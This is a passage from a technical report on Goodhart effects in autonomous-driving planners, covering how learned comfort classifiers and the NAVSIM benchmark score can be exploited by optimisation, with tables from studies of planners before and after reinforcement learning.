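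Those percentages are only illustrative, because the formula is for vertical motion and the sway is sideways. The frequency weighting matters little at 0.2 cycles per second, but 0.8 m/s² sideways may sicken a different number of people than the same acceleration up and down. It is also an assumption that sickness in cars grows with the square root of time. The example depends only on half an hour of swaying being much more sickening than half a minute.

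The sway is an extremal effect of the type Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency, in which selecting for high scores leads outside the region where a learned relationship holds. Their example is a curve fitted with a low-degree polynomial because the higher-order terms were small in the observed range. The comfort classifier is missing a term for duration because every rated clip lasted 30 seconds.

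Their other type is a change of regime, in which the relationship between the proxy and the goal is different at extreme values. They mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds the range they were built for. A comfort classifier could similarly miss brief jolts if engineers smoothed them out of the motion data, as Scharringa did. A planner minimising jerk computed from the smoothed data could then make brief, sharp corrections that hardly affect the score.

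Scoring each plan more accurately would not stop the sway, because an eight-second trajectory contains fewer than two weaves and no single weave makes anyone ill. *RIFT* (2025), which trains simulated traffic, reports a related weakness. It attributes its vehicles' poor comfort partly to a reward that measures comfort state by state and so fails to capture discomfort over a longer trajectory.

Dragan's example of a danger missing from the training data is a robot that encounters lava for the first time on the way to its goal. The patched road is the missing danger here, but the passenger notices the problem much later.

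### Interventions and opponents

A causal Goodhart effect can occur even when the classifier has learned a real correlation. Suppose human drivers in the rated clips used the overtaking lane mostly when traffic was light, and the light traffic made their passengers more comfortable. Selecting recorded clips from that lane would then yield comfortable rides. But when the planner moves the car into that lane in heavy traffic to raise the score, the traffic stays heavy, and the passenger now has an impatient driver close behind.

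Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation, because the action changes the measure but not the causes of the goal. They also describe a milder case, in which the action changes a shared cause of the measure and the goal. If the robotaxi slows to 70 km/h, the patches jolt it less and the passenger is more comfortable, so the better score reflects a real improvement. But once speed is fixed, the remaining differences between scores depend on other causes, including error, and optimising the score further improves comfort less.

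A causal effect can occur without any mistake about how things work. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, someone planning windmills models the wind correctly, but the windmills then slow it down. A robotaxi company could have the same problem if it correctly identified the quietest lane and sent its entire fleet there.

An adversarial effect requires another party with a different goal. Suppose a mapping company supplies the robotaxi with possible routes, and shops pay the company to send traffic past them. The company knows that the car chooses routes by comfort score, so it offers only high-scoring routes that pass those shops. The robotaxi operator's selection then serves the shops.

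Incentives can create such an opponent. The cobra effect is named after a supposed British bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. In the constructed example, the operator pays the firm that supplies the planner a bonus for high average comfort scores. The firm discovers that the operator scores only one 30-second window per trip, and programs the car to brake late outside that window to save time.

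The planner is not an opponent in this sense. The regressional and extremal effects would appear even if it generated trajectories at random and kept the one with the highest score.

### Gradient search and adversarial examples

Planners differ in how extensively they search for a high score. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024) describes one that, like Phan-Minh and colleagues' planner, only selects from a set of generated trajectories. Its scoring network learned from 80 hours of expert driving to rate how human-like each trajectory is. If a comfort classifier did the scoring instead, the planner could select a wrongly scored trajectory only if its generator had produced it.

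Gradient search changes the trajectory itself. Software can calculate how much a neural network's output would rise if each input changed slightly, and this list of slopes is the gradient. Let *z*(*x*) be the log-odds of comfort that the classifier gives trajectory *x*, where 0 corresponds to a 50 percent probability. The planner then repeats the step

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + η∇z(xₖ)

where η sets the size of the step. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Network Trajectory Predictors* (2022) applies the same kind of step to trajectories, with a minus sign because it minimises a cost. It projects the result back onto the trajectories that meet its constraints. A planner would need a similar projection to keep the car on the road.

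The gradient is effective because it combines many small changes that all raise the comfort score. Eight seconds of driving, with ten points a second and two coordinates per point, is 160 numbers. Suppose for this calculation that the classifier is a neural network that reads these numbers directly, and that moving any coordinate by one centimetre changes the log-odds by 0.03. If the planner moves every coordinate one centimetre in the direction that raises the score, the log-odds rise by 4.8, and a trajectory with a 50 percent comfort probability now gets 99.2 percent. Random sampling would practically never find this trajectory, which the gradient finds in one step, because most of the changes cancel when each coordinate moves a centimetre in a random direction. The typical change in log-odds is then 0.03 × √160, or 0.38, which raises the probability to 59 percent when it happens to be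 upward.

A passenger might well feel a one-centimetre change in a trajectory that nobody would notice on a map. If a coordinate alternates between one centimetre too high and one centimetre too low every tenth of a second, the planned acceleration swings between +4 and −4 m/s². A real car could not follow this exactly, and its controller would smooth out much of the shaking. Giving the classifier jerk as an explicit input, as in the main example, would expose the shaking but not the sway.

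An adversarial example is an input altered to make a network err. In a well-known demonstration, changes too small for people to see made a network label a picture of a lion as a library. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) showed that a search for images that fool a network can also start from random images. The search kept the images that the network scored most confidently, mutated them and repeated the process. The network misread only 0.94 percent of handwritten digits. Within 50 generations, every run had produced images that looked nothing like digits but that the network classified as digits with at least 99.99 percent confidence.

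A network trained on 1.3 million photographs was harder to fool this way. The result depended on how the search built its candidates as well as how many it tried. Changing pixels one by one produced a median confidence of only 21.6 percent after 20,000 generations, while evolving regular patterns produced a median of 88.1 percent after 5,000.

The patterns often contained some feature typical of the class, such as red stitching on a white background for a baseball. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the search only has to produce features that distinguish one class from the others, not the rest of the object. Low jerk could be such a feature for a comfort classifier. It distinguishes comfortable clips from uncomfortable ones, and the sway has low jerk but lacks the other qualities of a comfortable ride. The researchers also retrained the digit network on its fooling images, labelled as such.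 The network learned to reject them, but a new search still found others that fooled it, even after many rounds of retraining.

A planner can find adversarial examples even when no one is trying to fool the classifier. It searches for trajectories with high comfort scores, and some trajectories score high only because the classifier is wrong about them. When those trajectories are unlike the ones the classifier was trained on, Manheim and Garrabrant call the result an extremal effect.

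*Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) says that powerful trajectory optimisers exploit learned models, and that the resulting plans often look more like adversarial examples than optimal trajectories. The paper discusses models that predict how the world responds to actions, rather than models that score comfort, but the search is of the same kind. It adds that many planners use simple gradient-free methods to avoid this problem.

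Janner and colleagues' own planner starts with noise and refines it step by step into a trajectory resembling its training data. The gradient of a learned reward model can steer each step. In effect the planner samples trajectories in proportion to

p(τ) × h(τ)

where *p* is how likely trajectory τ is under the training data and *h* is how desirable it is. If *h* were the classifier's comfort probability, raising it from 0.5 to nearly 1 would only double a trajectory's weight, so a very unusual trajectory would remain unlikely. But the method also has a setting that multiplies the gradient. Setting it to 10 roughly raises *h* to the tenth power, and the same improvement then multiplies the weight by about 1,000.

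Some networks resist gradient search better than others. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) finds that models trained by reinforcement learning have smaller gradients than models trained on labelled examples, and that these gradients change direction more during an attack. A classifier trained on passenger ratings is trained on labelled examples. Weak gradients do not show that a model makes fewer mistakes, since a search can find mistakes without gradients, as Nguyen and colleagues' evolutionary search did using only the model's score. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (2025) notes that gradient-free attacks can be slow and unreliable, while gradient attacks generally work but require access to the model. A company's own planner could easily have that access, though outsiders often don't.

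### The nearest documented cases

No published experiment or account of deployed cars appears to describe a planner exploiting a learned comfort classifier. This is weak evidence that it has not happened, because companies have little reason to publish such failures. The closest cases involve other kinds of rewards and metrics.

Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *To Route or to Adapt?*, tested a planner on maps of three places where it had not been trained. Its training reward included comfort alongside progress, route alignment and safety. For each scene, four versions of the planner each proposed a trajectory. When the researchers picked the trajectory with the highest training reward, it strayed an average of 26.6 metres sideways from the line of the starting lane. When they always used the version trained nearest to the test area, the average was 13.7 metres. Choosing by reward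 therefore nearly doubled the sideways distance, even with only four candidates. The result doesn't isolate the effect of the comfort term, though, and a car that follows a bend perfectly also moves away from that line.

The sideways measure was also easy to satisfy with bad trajectories. Two methods that adapt the planner while it is in use achieved low values by producing trajectories that hardly moved or that ignored the scene. Another method chose the version whose repeated trajectories agreed best, which favoured short trajectories.

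In other experiments, optimisation improved the plans' scores but made the driving worse. Li and colleagues used a reward to fine-tune a planner on data from three cities. Its planned trajectories then strayed less in a fourth city, but it did worse in closed-loop tests, where each action affects what the car faces next. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) reports the same pattern after further training on a trajectory reward. The planner's open-loop score, which assesses plans without driving them, rose, while its closed-loop success rate fell from 84.4 to 78.1 percent. Training the same starting model with a different reward raised the success rate to 95.2 percent.

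Comfort metrics that don't use a classifier can also mislead. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) compares eight driving models and finds that a standard benchmark's comfort score misses a trade-off between comfort and speed. The trade-off appears when comfort is calculated by distance. After adjustment for speed, the most comfortable of the eight was a model whose training reward had no comfort term.

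## Driving planners tuned to a benchmark with a comfort score

NAVSIM is a public benchmark for self-driving planners, and comfort is one of the five parts of its score. Researchers introduced the score to compare planners and soon began training planners to raise it. These planners are the closest published counterpart to one that optimises a comfort classifier, although NAVSIM scores comfort using hand-written limits on motion rather than a model of passengers' ratings. Some planners optimise the score itself and others optimise a neural network's prediction of it, so the results also help to distinguish harm caused by the score from harm caused by predicting it badly.

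### How NAVSIM scores a trajectory

In *NAVSIM* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, the planner receives sensor data from one moment of a recorded drive, along with the car's speed and acceleration and an instruction to go left, right or straight on. It proposes a trajectory for the next four seconds. A simulated controller then steers a simple model of the car along that trajectory, while the other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. The score for the scene is

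score = no collision × drivable area × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

"No collision" is 0 if the car causes a crash with another road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 1 otherwise. "Drivable area" is 0 if the car leaves the road. These two terms multiply everything else, so a zero in either makes the whole score zero. Progress is the distance covered along the route divided by the distance that PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, could safely cover, capped at 1. Time to collision is 0 if, at any moment, the car would soon hit another vehicle if it kept its speed and heading, and 1 otherwise. Comfort is 1 if the simulated motion stays within every limit for the whole four seconds and 0 otherwise.

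Recorded human drivers averaged 100 percent on both multipliers and on time to collision, 99.9 on comfort and 87.5 on progress. Their total is therefore

(5 × 87.5 + 5 × 100 + 2 × 99.9) / 12 = 94.8

This shortcut works only because the human drivers never failed a multiplier. *S2Planner* (2026) warns against applying the formula to averages. For TransFuser, an established planner, doing so gives 80.1, but the actual score is 84.0. The benchmark scores each scene before averaging, and a scene that fails a multiplier also counts as zero progress, so working from the averages penalises the same failure twice.

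Human drivers score 5.2 points below the maximum, and they lose nearly all of those points on progress. A planner can beat their average only by travelling further in four seconds than they did.

Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, list the comfort limits:

| Motion | Limit |
|---|---|
| Braking | 4.05 m/s² |
| Speeding up | 2.40 m/s² |
| Sideways acceleration | 4.89 m/s² |
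| Jerk in any direction | 8.37 m/s³ |
| Lengthwise jerk | 4.13 m/s³ |
| Rate of turning | 0.95 rad/s |
| Change in rate of turning | 1.93 rad/s² |

The limit on sideways acceleration has no effect, because the simulated car's sideways acceleration is always recorded as zero. A car could take a corner with a radius of 11 metres at 10 m/s, turning at 0.9 radians per second, and pass the comfort check, even though its passengers would feel a sideways acceleration of about 9 m/s², nearly as strong as gravity. The slow sway on the patched road, with a peak jerk of only 1.0 m/s³, would pass too.

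### The price of discomfort

Failing comfort lowers the score by two twelfths, or about 0.17. Progress has a weight of 5, so a progress gain of 0.4 exactly offsets this loss. Suppose a cautious trajectory has a progress of 0.55 and passes comfort, while a harsh one has a progress of 1.0 and fails it. If both are safe, the cautious trajectory scores 0.81 and the harsh one 0.83. The comfort penalty doesn't grow after a trajectory breaks one limit, so braking at 8 m/s² is penalized no more than braking at 4.1 m/s².

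Inside the limits, a planner that gains even a little progress by braking at 4.0 m/s² instead of 0.5 gets a higher total.

Planners rarely come close to the limits, however. Zhu and colleagues evaluated 24 planner configurations on the benchmark's 12,146 test scenes, and the planners failed the comfort check in 410 of 291,504 cases (0.14 percent). On a harder set of scenes, they also measured how close two versions of one planner and human drivers came to any limit. At their closest, the trajectories reached about a third of the limit on average, so neither version of the planner was exploiting the threshold by driving just inside it.

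A comfort score that nearly every trajectory passes cannot separate good planners from bad ones. In *NAVSIM*'s comparison, six planners scored between 99.8 and 100 on comfort, while their total scores ranged from 20.6 to 84.0. The planner with the lowest total, which keeps the car's speed and heading constant, scored 100 on comfort even though it left the road in 42 percent of scenes. Two versions of a much stronger planner in *Driving on Registers* (2026), with totals of 94.0 and 94.6, also scored 100 on comfort.

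*NAVSIM* suggests that planners learn smooth motion naturally by imitating people. The choice of scenes may be part of the explanation, because the benchmark excludes those in which the human driver scored below 0.8. A human who broke a comfort limit could score at most 10/12, or 0.83, and would avoid exclusion only with a progress score of at least 0.92. The filter therefore removes most of the scenes in which a person had to drive harshly, which are where comfort and safety are most likely to conflict.

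The comfort score is almost always 1, so it adds the same two twelfths to the reward for nearly every safe trajectory. The optimiser therefore improves safety and progress, much as it would with no comfort term, except that very harsh motion is still penalised.

### Seven planners before and after optimisation

*NAVSIM* gives good evidence that its score measured something useful before planners began to optimise it. The paper tested 151 planners in a closed-loop simulator. The NAVSIM score predicted the simulator's score better than distance from the recorded human path did, including within each of the five planner types. Most of these planners had not been built to raise the NAVSIM score.

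The winning planner in a 2024 competition on the benchmark used a network trained to predict the parts of the score for many sampled trajectories. It chose the trajectory with the best combination of predicted scores and resemblance to human driving. The planner scored 91.3, against 83.9 for TransFuser.

Zhu and colleagues asked whether gains like this reflect better driving. They compared an earlier version of each of seven published planners with one optimised for the score or something close to it. For five planners, the earlier version was trained to imitate human driving and the optimised version was trained further by reinforcement learning. GTRS-Dense learned to predict the score instead of expert driving. TOAD leaves its planner unchanged and searches for a trajectory while driving. It samples 64 trajectories, keeps the eight with the best predicted scores, samples again around those,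 and repeats this for ten rounds.

The researchers used several measures that are not in the score. Heading jitter adds up how abruptly the direction of the planned path changes from one half-second to the next. Smoothing displacement is the furthest any planned point moves when each is replaced by the average of itself and its two neighbours. A straight line at constant speed scores zero on both.

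| Planner | NAVSIM score | Heading jitter (rad) | Smoothing displacement (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.50 → 1.69 | 0.105 → 0.288 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.64 → 1.56 | 0.109 → 0.281 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.48 → 0.55 | 0.116 → 0.212 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.881 → 0.909 | 0.62 → 1.99 | 0.103 → 0.387 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.99 → 0.78 | 0.157 → 0.126 |
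| GTRS-Dense | 0.893 → 0.903 | 0.48 → 0.50 | 0.088 → 0.087 |
| TOAD | 0.948 → 0.949 | 0.39 → 0.25 | 0.127 → 0.129 |

In the first four rows, the score rose but the plans became rougher on both measures. In one illustrated scene, a visibly wavering plan from the optimised DiffusionDrive scored 0.979 and the human driver's trajectory scored 0.878, though both passed the comfort check.

NoRD improved on every measure in the table, so optimising the score does not always make plans rougher. NoRD chooses from a fixed set of trajectories taken from human driving, which may have kept its plans from getting rougher, but it also began with the lowest score and had the most room to improve. The changes for GTRS-Dense and TOAD were small or mixed, and TOAD's gain in score was too small to distinguish from zero.

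The score could also miss errors unrelated to smoothness. For example, it gives no weight to driving on the correct side of the road. Zhu and colleagues constructed 42 pairs of trajectories that were nearly identical in every scored respect, except that one trajectory in each pair travelled against the traffic direction, for 8.8 metres on average. The average difference in score was 0.00002.

### Rough plans and the ride they produce

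Passengers feel the car's motion, which can differ from the planned trajectory. In NAVSIM, a simulated controller smooths out much of the plan's roughness before the benchmark measures comfort. After reinforcement learning, ReCogDrive-2B's average peak planned acceleration rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², but the simulated car's peak rose only from 0.88 to 1.20. Qwen-Drive's planned peak rose from 0.67 to 1.65, while its simulated peak fell slightly.

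This explains why optimising for the score did not discourage rough plans. When Zhu and colleagues smoothed the optimised DiffusionDrive's plans, they removed at least 70 percent of the heading jitter and changed the score by less than 0.01. They also smoothed the speed changes in Qwen-Drive's plans, which nearly halved the largest change and lowered the score by 0.0002. Smoothing plans is part of a controller's job, and if a real car's controller did it equally well, passengers might not notice the roughness.

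An eighth planner, Plan-R1, gives better evidence about the ride. The researchers tested it in nuPlan, the simulator that NAVSIM's score is based on, and measured the motion of the simulated car itself over 15 seconds, with the planner making a new plan ten times a second. Comfort was again scored as pass or fail, and it had a fifth of the weight in the averaged part of Plan-R1's training reward.

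After reinforcement learning, the overall score rose from 0.855 to 0.889 when other vehicles repeated their recorded movements and from 0.810 to 0.877 when they reacted to the car. Peak lengthwise jerk also rose, by 18 percent in the first setting (from 0.77 to 0.90 m/s³) and by 24 percent in the second (from 0.85 to 1.05 m/s³). But the comfort score showed no reliable change in the first setting and fell only from 0.996 to 0.987 in the second.

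This result is the study's closest example of a planner raising its score by making the ride worse for passengers, though it is a mild one. The peak jerk of 1.05 m/s³ is about a quarter of NAVSIM's limit, and the car also made more progress and left the road less often. Many passengers would accept that exchange, but the score's designers never decided whether to make it, because both rides scored close to the maximum on the comfort term.

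The score also doesn't favour the gentlest trajectory when a planner's best candidates tie. The optimised DiffusionDrive generated 800 candidates for each of 450 difficult scenes. In 274 scenes, several candidates tied for the highest score, with an average of 147 in each tie. Peak planned sideways acceleration within the tied groups ranged from 0.98 to 6.29 m/s².

An obvious fix is to replace the pass-or-fail comfort term with one that falls gradually as motion becomes harsher. Zhu and colleagues rescored the existing trajectories with three versions of such a term. The optimised DiffusionDrive stayed ahead of its predecessor under all three, although the strictest cut its lead by a quarter on one set of scenes and by a third on another. A gradual score still measures the motion after the controller has smoothed it, and rescoring old trajectories doesn't show how a planner trained on a gradual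 score would drive.

### When the controller changes

The optimised planners also depended on the controller. Zhu and colleagues ran five of the pairs in a simulator called WorldEngine, where each planner makes a new plan every half-second for four seconds. In one condition, a controller like NAVSIM's followed the plans. In the other, called playback, the simulator moved the car directly to the planned positions.

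| Planner | Change in score with the controller | Change in score under playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | +0.218 | −0.236 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | +0.158 | −0.200 |
| Qwen-Drive | +0.136 | −0.388 |
| NoRD | +0.186 | +0.156 |
| TOAD | +0.073 | +0.093 |

Three planners that improved with the controller became much worse without it. Under playback, optimisation raised the number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive left the road from 26 to 111 of the 288 scenes. Repeated planning caused the problem. In a separate test that kept Qwen-Drive's first plan for the whole four seconds, removing the controller hardly changed its score.

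An earlier set of playback runs shows how this happens. About 83 percent of the optimised Qwen-Drive's plans had the car slowing down over the following half-second, but each new plan tended to replace that slowdown with a higher speed. In one scene the car went from 4.9 to 17.1 m/s in four seconds and left the road.

The comfort term hardly changed during this collapse. Under playback, it stayed at 1.00 for both ReCogDrive planners and fell from 1.00 to 0.97 for Qwen-Drive.

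Playback is unrealistic because no car jumps to its planned position, so these results do not predict how the planners would drive on a road. They do show that a gain measured with one controller may not hold with another. The scenes were also chosen because another planner had failed in them, and the other vehicles did not react. Zhu and colleagues tested published planners without retraining them, so their error margins account for the choice of scenes but not for variation between training runs. No passengers rated any of the trajectories, and heading jitter and smoothing displacement are only proxies for what passengers would feel.

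### Comfort in NAVSIM v2

The benchmark's second version changes the score considerably. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) gives the weights. With the new comfort terms written out, the formula is

score = no collision × drivable area × driving direction × traffic lights × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × lane keeping + 2 × history comfort + 2 × extended comfort) / 16

History comfort applies the old limits to a longer period of motion. *CodeWAM* (2026) explains that this metric joins the simulated trajectory to the car's recorded past, so it can detect a jolt when the new plan takes over. Extended comfort compares the simulated motion from two successive plans where they overlap in time. The typical difference must be at most 0.7 m/s² in acceleration, 0.5 m/s³ in jerk, 0.1 rad/s in rate of turning and 0.1 rad/s² in the change of that rate. A planner that keeps changing its plan fails this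 test, even if each plan would be comfortable when followed to the end.

Both tests revealed problems that the original score had missed. When Zhu and colleagues rescored the DiffusionDrive trajectories, history comfort was 0.984 for the earlier version and 0.891 for the optimised one. The optimised version's lead in total score shrank from 0.029 to 0.003, too little to distinguish from zero.

Extended comfort fell much further in three of the four pairs that the researchers ran through v2's full two-stage procedure. *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) describes how this procedure tests the planner again in follow-up scenes, gives the most weight to those near the end of its first trajectory, and multiplies the scores from the two stages. In the original scenes, optimisation cut extended comfort from 0.764 to 0.329 for ReCogDrive-2B, from 0.769 to 0.204 for ReCogDrive-8B and from 0.813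 to 0.342 for Qwen-Drive. None of the three reliably gained in total score under v2. NoRD's extended comfort rose from 0.604 to 0.653, and its total score also rose.

The new version therefore works well as a check on planners optimised for the old one. This is easier than serving as an optimisation target, because these planners had no opportunity to exploit the new terms. Some evidence on driving direction, which v2 scores and the original did not, is encouraging. When TOAD searched for high v2 scores, its compliance with driving direction rose slightly. Testing whether the comfort terms would hold up as well would require planners trained to satisfy them.

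Several old weaknesses remain. The two comfort terms together have a quarter of the weight in the averaged part, up from a sixth, but a progress gain of 0.4 still offsets failing either one. Both terms are still pass or fail. Of the 450 difficult scenes, 269 had ties for the highest score under v2, compared with 274 before. A sway that continued smoothly from one plan to the next could pass both tests, and four seconds is still too short to reveal motion sickness.

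Version 2 also adds a human-reference filter. If the recorded human driver scored zero on some part of the score, every planner gets full marks for that part in that scene. This avoids penalising a planner for braking hard where a person had to do the same. But if the human scored zero on comfort, a planner loses no comfort points however roughly it drives, even if it is rough in ways the human was not. An early version of the scoring program applied the filter incorrectly, so *DriveFuture* (2026) separately marks scores from before the correction, which are not comparable with later ones.

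### Where an expert disagrees with the score

*DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that human drivers do not get full marks on v2 either. They averaged 0.90 on the test scenes, losing points mainly for slow progress and for leaving the centre of the lane. Many had good reasons, such as moving over to pass a stopped vehicle.

The researchers collected 1,166 test pairs, each with the human driver's trajectory and an alternative from a fixed library. In 663 pairs, one trajectory kept to its lane and the other made more progress. In the remaining 503, the two differed only in progress. The paper's lead author, who had more than five years' experience in autonomous driving research, chose the better trajectory in each pair. The v2 score matched these choices 41.4 percent of the time, below the 50 percent expected by chance.

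One reason is that in the progress-only pairs, the score is always higher for the trajectory that goes further, but the annotator preferred that trajectory in only 199 of the 503 pairs. In the rest, the human driver's slower approach seemed better. By subtraction, the score's ranking matched the annotator's in about 43 percent of the lane-keeping pairs.

These percentages come from cases that Song and colleagues selected because they expected the score to misjudge them, so the score's agreement with the annotator could be much higher on ordinary driving. The study also apparently left out the human-reference filter, since the component averages for human drivers reproduce their total of 0.90 only without it. The filter would remove some of the disagreements. With it, a human who moved out of the lane to pass a stopped vehicle would lose no points for doing so and would win the comparison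 on progress, as the annotator usually thought they should.

This comparison excludes comfort. Human drivers averaged only 0.90 on extended comfort, but Song and colleagues did not investigate why, because comfort is subjective and hard to judge from a trajectory. One person's view of a diagram cannot replace passengers' ratings of the ride.

Song and colleagues then trained a model to make the same choices from camera images, a map, the car's motion and the scores for progress and lane keeping. It agreed with the annotator on 76.0 percent of the test pairs, but swapping the order of the two trajectories changed its answer on 18 percent of them. The researchers suggest that models like this could guide the training of planners. A planner trained this way could learn to exploit such inconsistencies.

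### Training on a learned prediction of the score

In *DriveReward*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained planners on a learned reward, and their results count partly against the pessimistic view of proxies. Their reward model takes a front-camera image and a proposed trajectory and predicts each part of the original NAVSIM score, including comfort. The score's formula then combines the predictions into a reward.

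The researchers used this reward to train a planner for Bench2Drive, a different benchmark in a different simulator, with 220 closed-loop routes. According to *DriveDPO* (2025), Bench2Drive's driving score combines route completion with penalties for violations, and comfort is reported separately. Chen and colleagues also trained the planner on the exact NAVSIM score, and on a version that added the model's judgements of whether the car followed instructions and obeyed traffic laws.

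| Training | Driving score | Routes completed successfully | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 40.2 | 14.5% | 42.9 |
| Learned prediction of the NAVSIM score | 51.4 | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| Exact NAVSIM score | 55.0 | 25.0% | 14.8 |
| Exact score plus two learned judgements | 57.1 | 27.2% | 11.4 |

Optimising the learned reward raised the planner's driving score from 40.2 to 51.4, a real improvement on a benchmark that the reward model was not trained on. But its comfort score fell by more than half, and across the four versions of the planner, every rise in driving score came with a fall in comfort score. Chen and colleagues discuss the driving scores but not the comfort scores.

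All three rewards included a comfort term. When the researchers used the learned reward to train planners on NAVSIM, comfort stayed at 100 for two of them and dropped to 99.8 for the third. They left comfort out of their test of reward models because its value was almost always 1. A team that looked only at NAVSIM's comfort score would have had no warning of the fall on Bench2Drive.

Errors in the learned prediction do not seem to be the main cause, since comfort fell further when the planner trained on the exact score. The learned reward may have reduced comfort less only because it changed the planner less. In another test, the learned reward helped only slightly in choosing among four trajectories for each scene. Choosing at random should score about 90.3, the planner's usual score. Choosing by the learned reward scored 90.5, while always choosing the trajectory with the highest true score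 would have scored 93.0.

Comfort may have fallen partly because the car got further along the route, since a car that stops early has fewer occasions to brake and turn. This can't fully explain low comfort, because the worst planner in the comparison had a driving score of 18.1 and a comfort score of only 22.6. Bench2Drive's comfort score is also a calculation rather than a passenger's opinion, so the fall from 42.9 to 19.2 does not directly measure how much worse the ride would feel.

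## Simulated drivers that avoid crashes by violent manoeuvres

The planners tuned to NAVSIM had a comfort term in their reward, even if it rarely made a difference. Rothenhäusler et al. trained driving policies (learned rules that turn what a car observes into its next action) without a comfort term. Their policies rarely crashed in simulation, but they drove in a way no passenger would accept. When the researchers limited how harshly the cars could move, the collision rate more than tripled.

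### Training without a comfort term

The experiments used PufferDrive, a two-dimensional simulator that rebuilds scenes from recorded Waymo traffic. The researchers trained on 80,000 scenes and tested on 10,000 others. Each scene lasts 9.1 seconds and runs in steps of 0.1 seconds. One policy drives every vehicle, and the simulator removes a vehicle when it reaches its goal, collides or leaves the road. The reward had simple terms for these events but none for comfort. Each version of the policy trained for 2 billion steps, with three random seeds.

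At every step the policy picks one of seven accelerations and one of 13 steering rates. Nothing limits how much these can change between steps, so a car can go from full braking to full throttle in a tenth of a second. The default accelerations are 0, ±1.33, ±2.67 and ±4 m/s², according to *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026), which covers policies trained in the same simulator. Switching from −4 to +4 m/s² in one step produces a jerk of 80 m/s³, about 19 times NAVSIM's limit for lengthwise jerk.

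The standard policy reached its goal 98.7 percent of the time and collided 0.48 percent. But on far more than a quarter of its steps, it exceeded even the aggressive limits in the Occupant's Preference Metric, which reflect the extremes of human driving. It broke the limit on sideways jerk most often. The worst jerk was about 46 times its limit, and the worst acceleration was nearly twice its limit.

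Rothenhäusler et al. conclude that such a collision rate measures how much the simulator permits rather than how well the policy drives. In individual scenes, they saw acceleration and jerk spike just before sharp turns and collisions, which is consistent with last-second evasion. Evasion is probably not the whole explanation, because cars can hardly have been in an emergency on more than a quarter of their steps. The reward also gave the policy no reason to drive smoothly when nothing was in the way.

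It may also have encouraged haste. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, point out that reinforcement learning discounts later rewards, so a policy earns more by arriving sooner. In the same simulator, their policy trained only on goals, collisions and road departures finished in 38 steps on average, while a version also trained to stay close to human driving took 64. If the discount were 1 percent per step, a goal worth 1 point would be worth 0.68 after 38 steps and 0.53 after 64.

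### Removing the harsh actions

Preventing these manoeuvres by removing the actions that break the comfort limits is harder than it sounds. PufferDrive has a mode in which the policy chooses a jerk value and the simulator keeps the resulting acceleration within bounds. This mode eliminated excessive acceleration but made the jerk violations worse, because some of the available jerk values exceeded the limit.

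Steering is difficult to limit because its effect depends on speed. For a car with speed *v*, steering angle δ and distance *L* between its axles,

sideways acceleration = *v*² tan δ / *L*

At small angles and steady speed, the sideways jerk is therefore about *v*²/*L* times the steering rate. If *j* is the jerk limit, the fastest permitted steering rate is

maximum steering rate ≈ *jL*/*v*²

A hypothetical car with *L* = 2.8 m and a jerk limit of 5 m/s³ may steer at up to 0.56 radians per second at 5 m/s, but only 0.035 at 20 m/s. Suppose the policy chooses from 13 steering rates, from −0.6 to 0.6 in steps of 0.1, and the simulator clips any rate over the limit to the nearest permitted value. At 5 m/s, clipping changes only the two outermost rates. At 20 m/s, it turns the six negative rates into −0.035 and the six positive rates into +0.035, so the policy can only hold the wheel still or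 turn it as fast as the limit allows. Rothenhäusler et al. call this grid collapse.

Their remedy is to recalculate the grid at every step. From the car's current motion, the program finds which combinations of acceleration and steering rate would keep the next step within all the limits. It checks the two together because braking changes how much sideways acceleration a given steering angle produces. It tests 17 steering rates, finds the permitted accelerations for each, and selects the largest rectangle of permitted combinations. It then spreads the usual seven accelerations and 13 steering rates across that rectangle. In the example at 20 m/s, the steering rates would be about 0.006 radians per second apart.

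The middle choice repeats the car's previous action whenever the limits allow. Since the same choice can now produce a different movement at each step, the policy also receives its last action and the edges of the rectangle as inputs. Violations almost disappeared, and the largest remaining one exceeded a jerk limit by 0.26 percent.

### What the limits cost

The researchers also tested the clipped grid and a fixed grid of jerk values small enough to stay within the limits. The last column below is 100 percent minus the other outcomes. The simulator removes vehicles after any of those outcomes, so the rest must still have been driving when the scene ended.

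| Limits | Actions | Reached goal | Collided | Left the road | Still driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fixed grid | 98.74% | 0.48% | 0.25% | 0.53% |
| Aggressive | Jerk grid | 96.39% | 1.79% | 1.00% | 0.82% |
| Aggressive | Clipped grid | 96.77% | 1.68% | 0.80% | 0.75% |
| Aggressive | Recalculated grid | 96.89% | 1.65% | 0.71% | 0.75% |
| Normal | Jerk grid | 92.32% | 2.39% | 1.27% | 4.02% |
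| Normal | Clipped grid | 92.51% | 2.12% | 1.22% | 4.15% |
| Normal | Recalculated grid | 92.73% | 2.27% | 1.15% | 3.85% |

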